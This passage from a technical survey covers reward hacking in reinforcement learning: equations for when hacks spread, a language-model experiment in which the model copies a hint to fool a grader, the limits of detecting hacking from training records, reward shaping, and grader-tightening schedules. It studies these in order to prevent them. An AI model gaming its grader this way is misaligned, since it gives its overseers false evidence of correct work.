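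p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The hacked share grows when this expression is positive.

The first term in the brackets is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. For example, if a sorting grader accepts any program that passes at least two tests, the constant program is a hack. If the policy learns to write simpler code because simple code crashes less often, the constant program may benefit even more than correct programs do. Leakage can also be negative, as when the policy learns that programs should use their input, which disfavours the constant program.

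The second term is hack bias. Hacks earn reward, so training makes them more likely, and this effect strengthens as their share grows. The term is never negative, so only negative leakage can stop the hacked share from growing. The factor p(1 − p) is the reward variance, which also sets the strength of the learning signal. High reward variance can therefore speed up hacking as well as learning.

In the simplest case, the policy has one output of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. The expression then reduces to (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the hacked share grows if hacks are already more common than correct outputs. The starting mix also mattered in simulations with a somewhat richer policy. When hacks made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, correctness rose with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

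Moya and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

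*Rate or Fate?* found that training drives out wrong outputs whenever J is positive, but that result treats grading errors as random, so no wrong output has a lasting advantage over another. J is positive here too, because the grader accepts every correct output and rejects some wrong ones. But copying the hint earns full reward every time, so its advantage lasts. Egashira and colleagues likewise conclude that overall error rates and J are poor guides to whether systematic errors will delay learning, make it level off or cause it to collapse.

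But systematic errors don't always lead to growing exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared models trained on about three weak tests per task with models trained on about 105 stronger ones. After 400 steps, the main model did only 0.20 percentage points worse on new tasks when trained on the weak tests. Most of the wrong programs that passed gave wrong outputs the models had already produced before training, rather than using new tricks, and all 55 wrong programs in the largest category were different.

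A buggy but honest program looks much like a correct one, so s_H and s_G may be nearly the same. In the equation, that would make both leakage and hack bias small, which could explain the result. A permissive test is more dangerous when it accepts answers that are easier to produce than a real solution and don't resemble one. The experiment used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training could still produce more exploitation.

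### Limits of feedback from the same grader

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, hacking can't be detected from the training data without further information about correctness. They imagine two situations with the same grader, starting policy and random choices. In one, every accepted output is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. Training never uses the true standard of correctness, so the outputs, rewards and updates are identical in both. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore give the same answer in both situations, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

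Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as a grading error depends on what the designers want. For example, a grader that checks only final answers will accept a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a false acceptance if the designers also want valid reasoning but not if they want only the right answer, and the training record looks the same in both cases.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are hacks isn't enough to identify them. A correction that uses only the training record can't guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct outputs less likely. Methods that only limit how far the policy can change therefore can't offer this guarantee, although they may still help on particular tasks.

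To do better, the designer needs new information about correctness. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which check whether particular accepted outputs are correct. Their method makes the audited hacks less likely without changing how much overall acceptance grows, at least for a small update. Since accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, any probability that the hacks lose goes to correct outputs. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

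A stricter grader, likewise, can remove hacks selectively only if it uses information about correctness that the lenient one did not. That information may already be available. If a lenient grader accepts any program that passes two of ten tests, requiring all ten uses results it had ignored. But catching a program that passes all ten and fails on other inputs takes more tests, an audit or knowledge of the task. In the GenProg case, for example, someone who knew that a sorted list must contain the same numbers as the original could have rejected the empty list.

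Moya and colleagues assume that the grader never rejects a correct output, but many strict graders sometimes do. Without this assumption, correctness can fall even while hacks become rarer, because training may eliminate correct outputs that the grader rejects. If false rejections are allowed, there are still limits on what can be learned from the training record, but the guarantee for the audit method no longer holds as stated.

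The equations also assume a fixed grader, so they describe training between changes to the grader but not the changes themselves. In the sorting exercise, switching from the nine-or-more grader to the all-or-nothing one cuts the hacked share from 10 in 12 to zero before the policy has learned anything new.

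## Shaped rewards that cannot change which policy is best

In a task that takes many steps, a designer can add rewards for progress toward the goal without changing the ranking of policies, so extra reward doesn't have to create degenerate solutions. The rule for doing this is easiest to understand from an example that violates it.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the system earned extra reward for riding toward the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought the bicycle closer to the goal and lost none on the rest. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward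 transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function in fact rewarded this behaviour.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. They treat a task as a sequence of states, where a state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, such as the bicycle's position, speed and tilt. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a score. States nearer the goal would usually get higher scores. When the policy moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's ordinary reward plus

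F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 1, late rewards count as much as early ones. In that case, moving to a state with a higher potential adds the difference in potential to the reward, and moving back subtracts it.

The theorem is that adding F does not change which policies are optimal, meaning which have the highest expected total reward. This is true even if the potential is a poor guide to the task.

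Ng and colleagues also show that any extra reward that isn't potential-based changes the optimal policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing more about the task can therefore rely only on the potential-based form.

### A loop with three states

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a small cycling problem in which each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A version with three states, A, B and C, shows the difference between the two kinds of extra reward. The rider starts at A and can go to B and then C. From C, the rider can enter the goal or return to A.

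Suppose the plain progress reward is 3 for moving from A to B, 3 for moving from B to C, and 0 for turning back. For the potential-based reward, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, with γ = 1.

| Step | Ordinary reward | Plain progress reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole loop | −3 | +6 | 0 |

With the plain progress reward, the rider gains 3 on every loop after step penalties. After 34 loops it has gained more than the reward for reaching the goal, and it can always gain more by looping again before reaching the goal. With the potential-based reward, the rider loses 3 on each loop, just as it would with no extra reward.

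The same cancellation happens on any path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra reward along a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting each step by the appropriate power of γ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the policy arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the policy acts. If the last state's potential is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every path from the same start by −Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected reward shifts by that amount too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay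 near-optimal.

The discount factor in the formula has to match the task's discount factor. If the task uses γ = 0.9 but the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the loop yields 3 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.84 in extra reward. With the correct formula, it yields 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.

A simpler fix for the circling bicycle would be to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this prevents repeated collection but can still change which path is best. Suppose a landmark one step off the road gives a single bonus of 3, and the detour there and back incurs a penalty of 2. The rider now gains 1 by taking the detour. Bonuses for every step are worse because they can reward the rider for delaying the end of the task.

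### The end of the episode

The cancellation depends on the last state having a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example in which the policy chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the policy learns to choose the state with no real reward. The same happens for any discount factor γ above about 0.1.

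The remedy is to count the potential as zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the policy has built up. In the cycling problem, entering the goal from C brings an extra reward of 0 − 6 = −6, which cancels the 6 that the rider earned on the way. The direct route is worth 98 with or without shaping. Dropping the extra reward for the last step wouldn't be enough, because the policy would keep the potential of the state just before it, which can also differ between paths.

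If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the state it has reached also counts as final and must have zero potential, even if the same state keeps its usual potential when another episode passes through it. Otherwise, the shaping rewards the policy for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that it may, and keeps improving its potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential, on the grounds that the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes together with the policy. The two positions may be compatible, since the sum above still cancels if the amount subtracted when the policy leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived there.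 Updating the potential only between episodes is one way to ensure this.

### Optimal policies and the speed of learning

The theorem does not cover how quickly training finds the best policies. Q-learning is a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that two Q-learners make the same updates from the same experiences if one receives potential-based reward and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates for a state, which is true of almost all methods for choosing actions from these estimates.

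The potential therefore works as an initial estimate of how good each state is. A good estimate speeds up learning, and in principle the best potential is the optimal policy's expected future reward from each state, which the designer usually doesn't know. Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Estimates that are too high avoid this in tasks without randomness.

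For methods that compare the total rewards of whole episodes, the extra reward may have no effect. It shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so it doesn't alter which change in parameters raises expected reward fastest. Nor does it shorten the minimum training time that Razin and colleagues derived from the reward variance, because adding the same constant to every total doesn't change the variance. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, explains that for methods that use advantages, shaping lowers the value of an action and the value of the state by the same amount, so the exact advantage doesn't change. The learner's estimate of the advantage can still improve, particularly early in training when the estimates are poor.

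*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running in a humanoid robot, reports that potential-based shaping has sped up learning in several experiments, but mostly in grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successful robot training has instead used direct shaped rewards, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the ordinary reward. A program that always returned an empty list got full marks on GenProg's tests. Shaping would leave that program tied with a correct one, and a potential that favoured short programs might help the system find the faulty program sooner.

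### Partial credit for a final answer

Partial credit is not potential-based, even with the share of tests passed as the potential, because a potential-based reward requires the last state to have a potential of zero. In the usual set-up for training a language model, the prompt is the first state, the finished response is the last one, and the grader gives a single reward. A potential-based reward would therefore add the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to every response to the same prompt, and GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group's mean.

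Breaking the work into drafts doesn't help separate the final answers. Suppose a policy in the sorting exercise receives credit for each draft according to the share of tests the draft passes. It gains 0.2 for writing the constant program and loses 0.2 on submitting it. For a nearly correct program, it gains 0.9 and loses 0.9. Both programs end up with zero, the same as a program that crashes, so the final rewards are those of the all-or-nothing grader.

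If the policy keeps the credit, the grader can score these programs differently, but the ranking of policies can change. For example, the pass-rate grader ranks the constant program above honest attempts, while the all-or-nothing grader ranks honest attempts higher. A policy that always wrote a correct program would be optimal under both graders, but if the model can't reach such a policy, the best one it can reach may differ between them. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it preserves the order of all policies, including weak ones.

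Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, offer another way to make rewards denser without changing the optimal policies. They prove that in a task without randomness, two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible paths in the same order, including ties. Their system learns a denser reward from pairs of paths ranked by the original reward, and in several simulated movement tasks it learned much faster than a standard method using the original reward. Writing a response without outside tools also meets the theorem's no-randomness condition, since each token the model chooses is added to the text. But an all-or-nothing grader ties all failed answers at zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward that ranks a nearly correct program above a crash.

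A designer can also limit extra reward to correct answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, gave correct answers between 0.8 and 1, depending on how highly a second model rated the reasoning, and wrong answers nothing, so a policy can't get the bonus without answering correctly. Averaged over two sets of benchmarks, the three models they trained this way scored about two to four percentage points higher than models trained on correctness alone.

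Zhang and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies. If two correct responses get reasoning scores of 0.3 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.86 and 0.98. A policy that alternates between them is optimal when only correctness counts, but not with the bonus. The bonus can even give a less accurate policy a higher average reward. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.1 averages 0.74, while one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9 averages 0.83. When every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus provides no learning signal.

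### Rewards for steps within a response

Potential-based shaping is more useful when training can reward separate steps of a response. *Length Value Model* describes how it could spread information about the final result over individual tokens without changing the total that the policy is trained to maximise. *TACO* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that use tools. It checks whether the model could answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the change. A tool call gets +1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and −1 if it does the opposite.

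The formal guarantee is hard to carry over to this kind of training. *TACO* treats the theorem as support for its design, not as a guarantee, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If a system rescales the rewards for different steps separately, a gain and a loss that used to cancel may no longer cancel. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which uses a proof-checking program to find the first error in a proof, likewise uses potential-based shaping only as a model for a good step reward. Its ideal potential rises while the proof has no errors and collapses at the first mistake.

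### When shaping has to be phased out

A designer can leave a potential-based reward in place throughout training if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the training method preserves the cancellation, and the ordinary reward is the one the designer wants. Removing the potential-based reward might change how fast the policy learns, but it would not change which policy is best.

Most other shaped rewards need phasing out, usually by reducing their weight to zero during training. These include progress rewards with no penalty for moving back, milestone bonuses, and partial credit that the policy keeps for a failed answer. While such a reward remains, the policy that scores highest may sacrifice some task performance to collect it. The exception is a reward for something the designer values in its own right. If Zhang and colleagues want well-organised reasoning as well as correct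 answers, for example, they have no reason to remove a bonus for organisation, but they must decide how much correctness to give up for it.

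## The case for tightening the grader during training

A designer can tighten a grader by phasing out a shaped reward, partial credit or a permissive test. The first grader gives the policy something to learn from, and stricter ones replace it as the policy improves. Whether this works depends on what the policy learns before the grader tightens and how easily later training can reverse it.

### Tightening schedules

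A tightening schedule consists of a sequence of graders G₀, G₁, …, G_K, each stricter than the one before, and a rule that assigns a grader to each training step. The rule never goes back to a more lenient grader, and it ends at G_K.

The simplest rule is a timetable. Fukunaga's *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* defines a schedule as a list of scoring functions and the time to spend on each. Other rules depend on performance, such as moving on when the policy succeeds more than half the time. In *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to reach a target within one of four tolerances. Their system chose a tolerance at random for each attempt, favouring those where the arm's success rate was changing fastest. It could return to a looser tolerance,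 so it only partly fits the definition.

A movement that ends within 2 centimetres of a target also ends within 5, so a tighter tolerance never accepts a movement that a looser one rejects. Fournier and colleagues suspect that the benefit of training on several tolerances may depend on this property. Test suites have it only if the designer keeps the old tests when adding new ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the larger suite replaced the original one, and the two had no test in common on 313 of 378 tasks. A program could therefore pass the larger suite and fail the smaller one, so switching to the larger suite isn't tightening in the strict sense, even though it catches more bugs.

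In the sorting exercise, moving from the pass-rate grader to the all-or-nothing grader is a tightening schedule with one switch. The nine-or-more grader can't go between them, because it gives a nearly correct program more reward than the pass-rate grader does.

### Origins in animal training

The idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called it shaping by successive approximation. Skinner studied a form of it in a 1938 book, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when a pigeon learned to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley.

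Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* quotes a 1951 article in which Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, gives food whenever the dog's head rises above it, and keeps moving to slightly higher lines. Each line is a stricter grader than the last. Skinner had apparently never tried this with a dog, but when *LOOK* magazine brought a Dalmatian to be trained, the dog was jumping up a wall within 20 minutes. Peterson thinks luck played a part, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers.

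In the book chapter *Shaping and Maintaining Operant Behavior* (2014 online edition), Skinner describes how to train a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall. The trainer first rewards a slight turn toward the spot, then positions closer to it, then a forward movement of the head, and finally only contact with the spot. This usually takes two or three minutes, whereas waiting for the first peck could take hours, days or weeks. Skinner adds that the final response may have zero probability at the start.

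In the 1990s, researchers applied the same idea to programs that evolve a population of candidate solutions, and called it incremental evolution. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen used it in 1997 to evolve neural networks that hunt prey, starting with prey that was easy to catch.

### The argument

The case for a tightening schedule in reinforcement learning has four premises:

1. The lenient stage moves the policy to a point where the strict grader sometimes gives reward.
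2. Degenerate solutions don't take over before the grader tightens.
3. After tightening, the policy unlearns whatever only the lenient grader accepted.
4. The final grader rejects degenerate solutions.

If all four are true, the policy gets an early learning signal at the cost of some bad habits, which it later loses.

### Getting within reach of the strict grader

A policy can earn more credit from a lenient grader without getting closer to a full solution. For example, a policy that learned to write dead ends like the first program in the grid exercise would be no closer to earning a reward from the strict grader.

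The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a lenient grader whose best outputs are also among the strict grader's best. Fukunaga used simulated evolution to choose the length and diameter of a probe that would punch into the soil of Mars. A design's score was the depth it reached divided by its length. The program scored designs on softer or harder soil for the first 30 of 100 generations, then switched to the target soil. Over 30 runs, starting with the softest soil led to significantly better designs than using the target soil throughout, while starting with the hardest soil led to significantly worse ones.

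Fukunaga gives two reasons why soft soil helped. The best probes had about the same dimensions in every soil, so progress in soft soil carried over. Soft soil was also easier to search, because every design that could physically exist got into the ground, whereas in harder soil some failed and scored zero. With only two dimensions to choose, Fukunaga could plot the scores and see that the best designs coincided, but nobody can do this for all the programs a language model might write.

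A lenient stage may also be unnecessary, as it was when Qwen3-4B learned to program in Fortran from an all-or-nothing reward. Starting leniently helps most when the strict grader almost never gives reward.

### Honest attempts against the constant program

In the sorting exercise, the lenient stage can leave the policy worse off. We can estimate the damage with replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which each type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. *Rate or Fate?* derives a similar equation for GRPO.

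Let h be the share of outputs that are honest attempts, and suppose the rest are constant programs. If their average rewards are r_h and r_c, then

growth rate of h = r_h − average reward

growth rate of 1 − h = r_c − average reward

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the log-odds of an honest attempt:

d/dt ln(h / (1 − h)) = r_h − r_c

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a version for separate training steps. Each step multiplies each output's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds of two outputs therefore change by the difference in their rewards.

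Under the pass-rate grader, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.11 and constant programs earn 0.20, so the log-odds of an honest attempt over a constant program fall by 0.09 per unit of time. Under the all-or-nothing grader, the rewards are 0.02 and 0, so the log-odds rise by 0.02. Undoing one unit of training under the pass-rate grader therefore takes 4.5 units under the all-or-nothing grader. If the policy starts with equal shares of the two behaviours, the share of honest attempts falls to 0.1% after about 77 units under the pass-rate grader, and returning to equal shares takes about 345 units under the all-or-nothing grader.

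The equation also assumes the policy always gets the average reward, but real training depends on samples. Suppose each training step uses 768 outputs, in 48 groups of 16. If 0.1% of outputs are honest attempts, a step includes fewer than one on average, and only 2% of honest attempts are correct. The strict grader then receives one correct program about every 65 steps. In almost all the other steps, every output earns zero and the policy doesn't change.

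Ordinary training recovers even more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that gradient ascent on a policy's scores resembles that equation, except that the update to each score is also proportional to that output's probability. With two behaviours, the log-odds change at 2h(1 − h) times the difference in rewards, where h is the share of honest attempts. That factor is 0.5 when the shares are equal but only 0.002 when honest attempts are at 0.1%. The ratio of 4.5 stays the same, since the factor slows the decline as much as the recovery.

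GRPO's rescaling makes the ratio much worse. In a group with one honest attempt and 15 constant programs, the honest attempt's advantage averages −2.94 under the pass-rate grader, because it scores lower than the constant programs 88% of the time. Under the all-or-nothing grader, it scores higher 2% of the time and otherwise ties, so its advantage averages +0.08. It would take 38 such groups in the strict stage to undo the effect of one in the lenient stage.

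### A race between skill and the shortcut

These calculations keep the policy's skill fixed, which is unfair to the lenient stage, because its purpose is to build skill. Suppose instead that honest attempts get better with practice. Let c be the probability that an honest attempt is correct, and let it rise at a rate of kh, so that k is the rate at which a policy making only honest attempts would improve. If nearly correct programs stay at 10% of honest attempts, the pass-rate grader gives

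d/dt ln(h / (1 − h)) = c − 0.11

Honest attempts decline until c reaches the break-even point of 11%, but the policy learns more slowly as they become rarer. The two equations have an exact solution. The quantities −ln(1 − h) and (c − 0.11)²/(2k) both change at the rate h(c − 0.11), so the difference between them never changes. If the starting values are h₀ and c₀, with c₀ below 0.11, honest attempts survive when

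k > (0.11 − c₀)² / (−2 ln(1 − h₀))

With c₀ at 2% and h₀ at one half, k must exceed about 0.58 percentage points per unit of time. The table shows what happens above and below this threshold.

| Skill gained per unit of full-time practice | Lowest share of honest attempts | Outcome if the lenient stage continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Approaches 0% | Skill stalls at 5.9% and the constant program takes over |
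| 0.6 points | 1.8% | Honest attempts recover |
| 0.8 points | 17% | Honest attempts recover |
| 1.6 points | 36% | Honest attempts recover |

The gain required depends heavily on the starting mix. If 90% of the policy's outputs are honest attempts at the start, 0.18 points per unit is enough, but if only 10% are, the gain must be 3.8. A designer can therefore make a lenient stage safer by starting with a policy that rarely uses the shortcut.

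Tightening early can also save a slow learner. In the table's first row, honest attempts still make up 25% of outputs when skill reaches 4%. If the grader tightens then, the two behaviours return to equal shares in about 27 units, even if skill doesn't improve further. But the lenient stage has done little by then to increase the share of correct programs. It starts at 1.0% of all outputs and peaks at about 1.1%, after which the decline in honest attempts outweighs the gain in skill. The designer could track this share by running the strict grader on the same outputs without using its scores for training.

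Ordinary bugs in a test suite may not lead to a takeover like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the share of wrong programs held steady or fell over 400 steps, and it didn't grow in a follow-up twice as long. But the tests in that study gave no partial credit, and the study found no easily produced output comparable to the constant program.

### Unlearning after the switch

Once the grader is strict, the constant program earns nothing, but a group of 16 constant programs produces no update because they all get the same reward. The policy can unlearn the shortcut only if it still produces some correct programs, so unlearning depends on the first two premises.

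*Rate or Fate?* shows that a behaviour whose probability is exactly zero can never recover. A softmax policy gives every output a positive probability, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* points out, so recovery is always possible in theory. But with one correct program every 65 steps, it could take longer than a designer is willing to keep training.

Animal training offers a further warning. In *Shaping and Maintaining Operant Behavior*, Skinner reports that behaviour persists much longer without reward if the animal was previously rewarded only some of the time. One pigeon made more than 10,000 responses after the rewards stopped. The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose. In the replicator model, past rewards matter only through the current mix of outputs, so a shortcut that earned reward occasionally is no harder to remove than an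 equally common one that earned it every time. Experiments are needed to test whether trained language models also behave this way.

Even when the strict grader works well, it removes only the behaviours it rejects. *Rate or Fate?* finds that when several behaviours are correct, training tends to settle on whichever was most common at the start. Suppose the lenient stage makes a slow sorting method more common than a fast one, and both pass all ten tests. The strict grader won't reverse this, and further training may make the slow method even more common.

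### What the final grader has to reject

A tightening schedule leads the policy toward whatever its last grader rewards. Skinner gives the example of a busy parent who ignores a child's quiet requests but answers louder ones. As the parent gets used to the noise, the parent answers only even louder requests, and the child learns to whine. This accidental tightening schedule worked, but its final standard rewards the wrong thing.

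Final graders for code are often faulty too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. If the policy learns a wrong solution during the lenient stage and the final tests also accept it, tightening the grader won't remove it.

The final grader can be imperfect, however, as long as it rejects the shortcuts the policy has learned. A designer can check this before switching. In the same study, the researcher sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. This count was a good predictor of which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A designer could repeat the check on the current policy's outputs each time the grader tightens. The check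 requires stronger tests or a human reviewer for comparison, and a designer who already has a cheap and reliable one would do better to use it as the final grader.

### How similar successive stages must be

None of the four premises says how large each tightening step can be. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, prove that a sequence of tasks can greatly reduce the training time needed to guarantee a good policy for the last one. The main requirement is that a good policy for one stage is also nearly good enough for the next. The exact conditions are:

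- Only the reward function changes between stages. The possible actions and their effects stay the same, the number of states S is finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- A list of numbers, ω, describes each stage. For any two stages, the reward for the same action in the same state differs by at most a constant, L, times the distance between their values of ω.
- The distance between consecutive stages is at most of order 1/S².
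- The starting policy is already close to optimal for the first stage, with a shortfall below a threshold that is itself of order 1/S². The distribution of starting states also differs from the distribution of states that the best first-stage policy visits by no more than the distance between the first two stages.
- The policy is a table with a separate score for each action in each state, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Training estimates the gradient from samples and gives a bonus for varied actions, and every state has some chance of being the starting state.

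Each stage begins with the best policy from the previous one, and some episodes begin in states that this policy tends to visit. Under these conditions, training through K stages takes on the order of KS iterations. In an earlier analysis, training on the final task from an arbitrary policy takes on the order of S^(2S³) iterations.

The closeness condition works because small changes in reward can't make a good policy bad. Suppose a grader scores single outputs, and tightening it changes no output's reward by more than δ. The old best policy loses at most δ and no other policy gains more than δ, so the old policy is within 2δ of the new best. The theorem uses a similar bound for tasks with many steps. Each stage then starts close enough to its own optimum to avoid the slow early phase of learning.

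The theorem compares two guarantees, and the one for training from scratch is very loose, so the size of the improvement shouldn't be taken literally. With only three states, S^(2S³) is already about 6 × 10²⁵, far more iterations than such a small task would normally need. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated two-legged walker learned to reach a target speed, and training it on a sequence of rising speeds made no clear difference to its reward. After a million steps, the reward was about 4,210 with training on the final task from the start and 4,030 to 4,130 with the sequence, which is within the margin of error.

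The sorting exercise doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, even if the grader tightens very gradually. Suppose the reward is a blend,

(1 − λ) × pass-rate reward + λ × all-or-nothing reward

and λ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. No step changes any program's reward by more than 0.009. But constant programs earn 0.2(1 − λ) and honest attempts earn 0.02 + 0.09(1 − λ) on average, so without an improvement in skill the constant program stays ahead until λ passes about 0.82. The policy could spend the first four-fifths of the schedule learning the shortcut. The condition that fails is the one about the starting policy. A perfect policy would earn 1 under the first grader, and this one starts far below that.

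A switch between two 0/1 graders can't be gradual in the theorem's sense, because any output they disagree on loses its whole reward. In practice the switch may still be mild if the policy rarely produces such outputs. For example, reducing a robot's tolerance from 5 centimetres to 4 affects only movements that end between 4 and 5 centimetres from the target.

The rule for moving between stages can also skip the steps that make a schedule gradual. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that shift training toward the target tasks while keeping average performance above a set level. Such a method can keep the average high enough by mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones, with nothing in between. Their alternative requires the designer to define a distance between tasks, and then moves training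 through tasks of intermediate difficulty. An average can be misleading in a tightening schedule too. In the sorting exercise, a policy that writes only constant programs has an average pass rate of 0.20, nearly twice that of one that makes only honest attempts, so a rule that tightens the grader when the average reaches 0.20 would do so just as the last honest attempts disappear.

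## Tightening numerical tolerances in control tasks

In control tasks, the grader is often a distance check, which the designer tightens by reducing the tolerance. A robot hand that passes a 5-centimetre check but fails a 4-centimetre one needs to get at most a centimetre closer to the target. Small changes in motor commands usually move the hand a small distance, so the policy may need only a slight correction. By contrast, a program that passes nine of its ten tests may need a complete rewrite to pass the tenth. Distance checks therefore come closer than most graders to meeting the condition that a good policy for one stage is nearly good enough for the next.

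Loose tolerances also make early success far more common. If an untrained arm moves its hand to random points around it, its chance of hitting a spherical target is proportional to the target's volume. It is therefore 27,000 times as likely to hit a target 60 centimetres across as one 2 centimetres across.

### An obstacle near the target

A hand can also be close to the target but need a very different movement to reach it. Suppose the target is a button behind a sheet of glass, and a hand that reaches straight for it stops against the glass 3 centimetres away. This counts as a success with a tolerance of 5 or 4 centimetres, but not with a tolerance of 2. The arm has to go around the edge of the glass to touch the button, and this takes the hand further away at first. No small correction to the blocked movement will work, so the success rate can fall from nearly 100% to zero as soon as the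 tolerance drops below 3 centimetres.

Fournier and colleagues warn of a similar problem with rewards based on distance. For a complex robot, two targets that are close together may require very different movements. A designer who knows about the glass can start with a tolerance below 3 centimetres, or begin some attempts with the hand already behind the glass.

### Fixed timetables

The simplest tightening rule depends only on how long training has run. Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, set the tolerance ε at epoch k to

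ε = e_m + ((s − k) / s)^α × (e₀ − e_m)

Here e₀ is the starting tolerance, e_m is the final one, and s is the number of epochs between them. The exponent α controls the shape of the decline. Suppose the tolerance falls from 25 centimetres to 1. Halfway through, it is 13 centimetres if α is 1, 7 centimetres if α is 2, and 14.8 centimetres if α is 0.8, the value Luo and colleagues used. With an exponent below 1, the tolerance tightens fastest at the end, when the task is hardest.

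A timetable can also reduce the weight of a shaped reward. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, trained simulated animals to compete in pairs while their body shapes evolved. In one game, each animal tries to reach a line behind its opponent. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, and the designers added a shaped reward for moving toward the line. The total reward at generation t is

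κ × shaped reward + (1 − κ) × result of the game, where κ = max((T − t) / T, 0)

The weight κ falls linearly from 1 to zero at generation T = 1,000. A win therefore earns more as training goes on, so this counts as tightening only when the rewards are compared on a common scale. Dividing the total by 1 − κ keeps the value of a win fixed and multiplies the shaped reward by κ / (1 − κ). This multiplier is 3 at generation 250, 1 at 500 and zero at 1,000.

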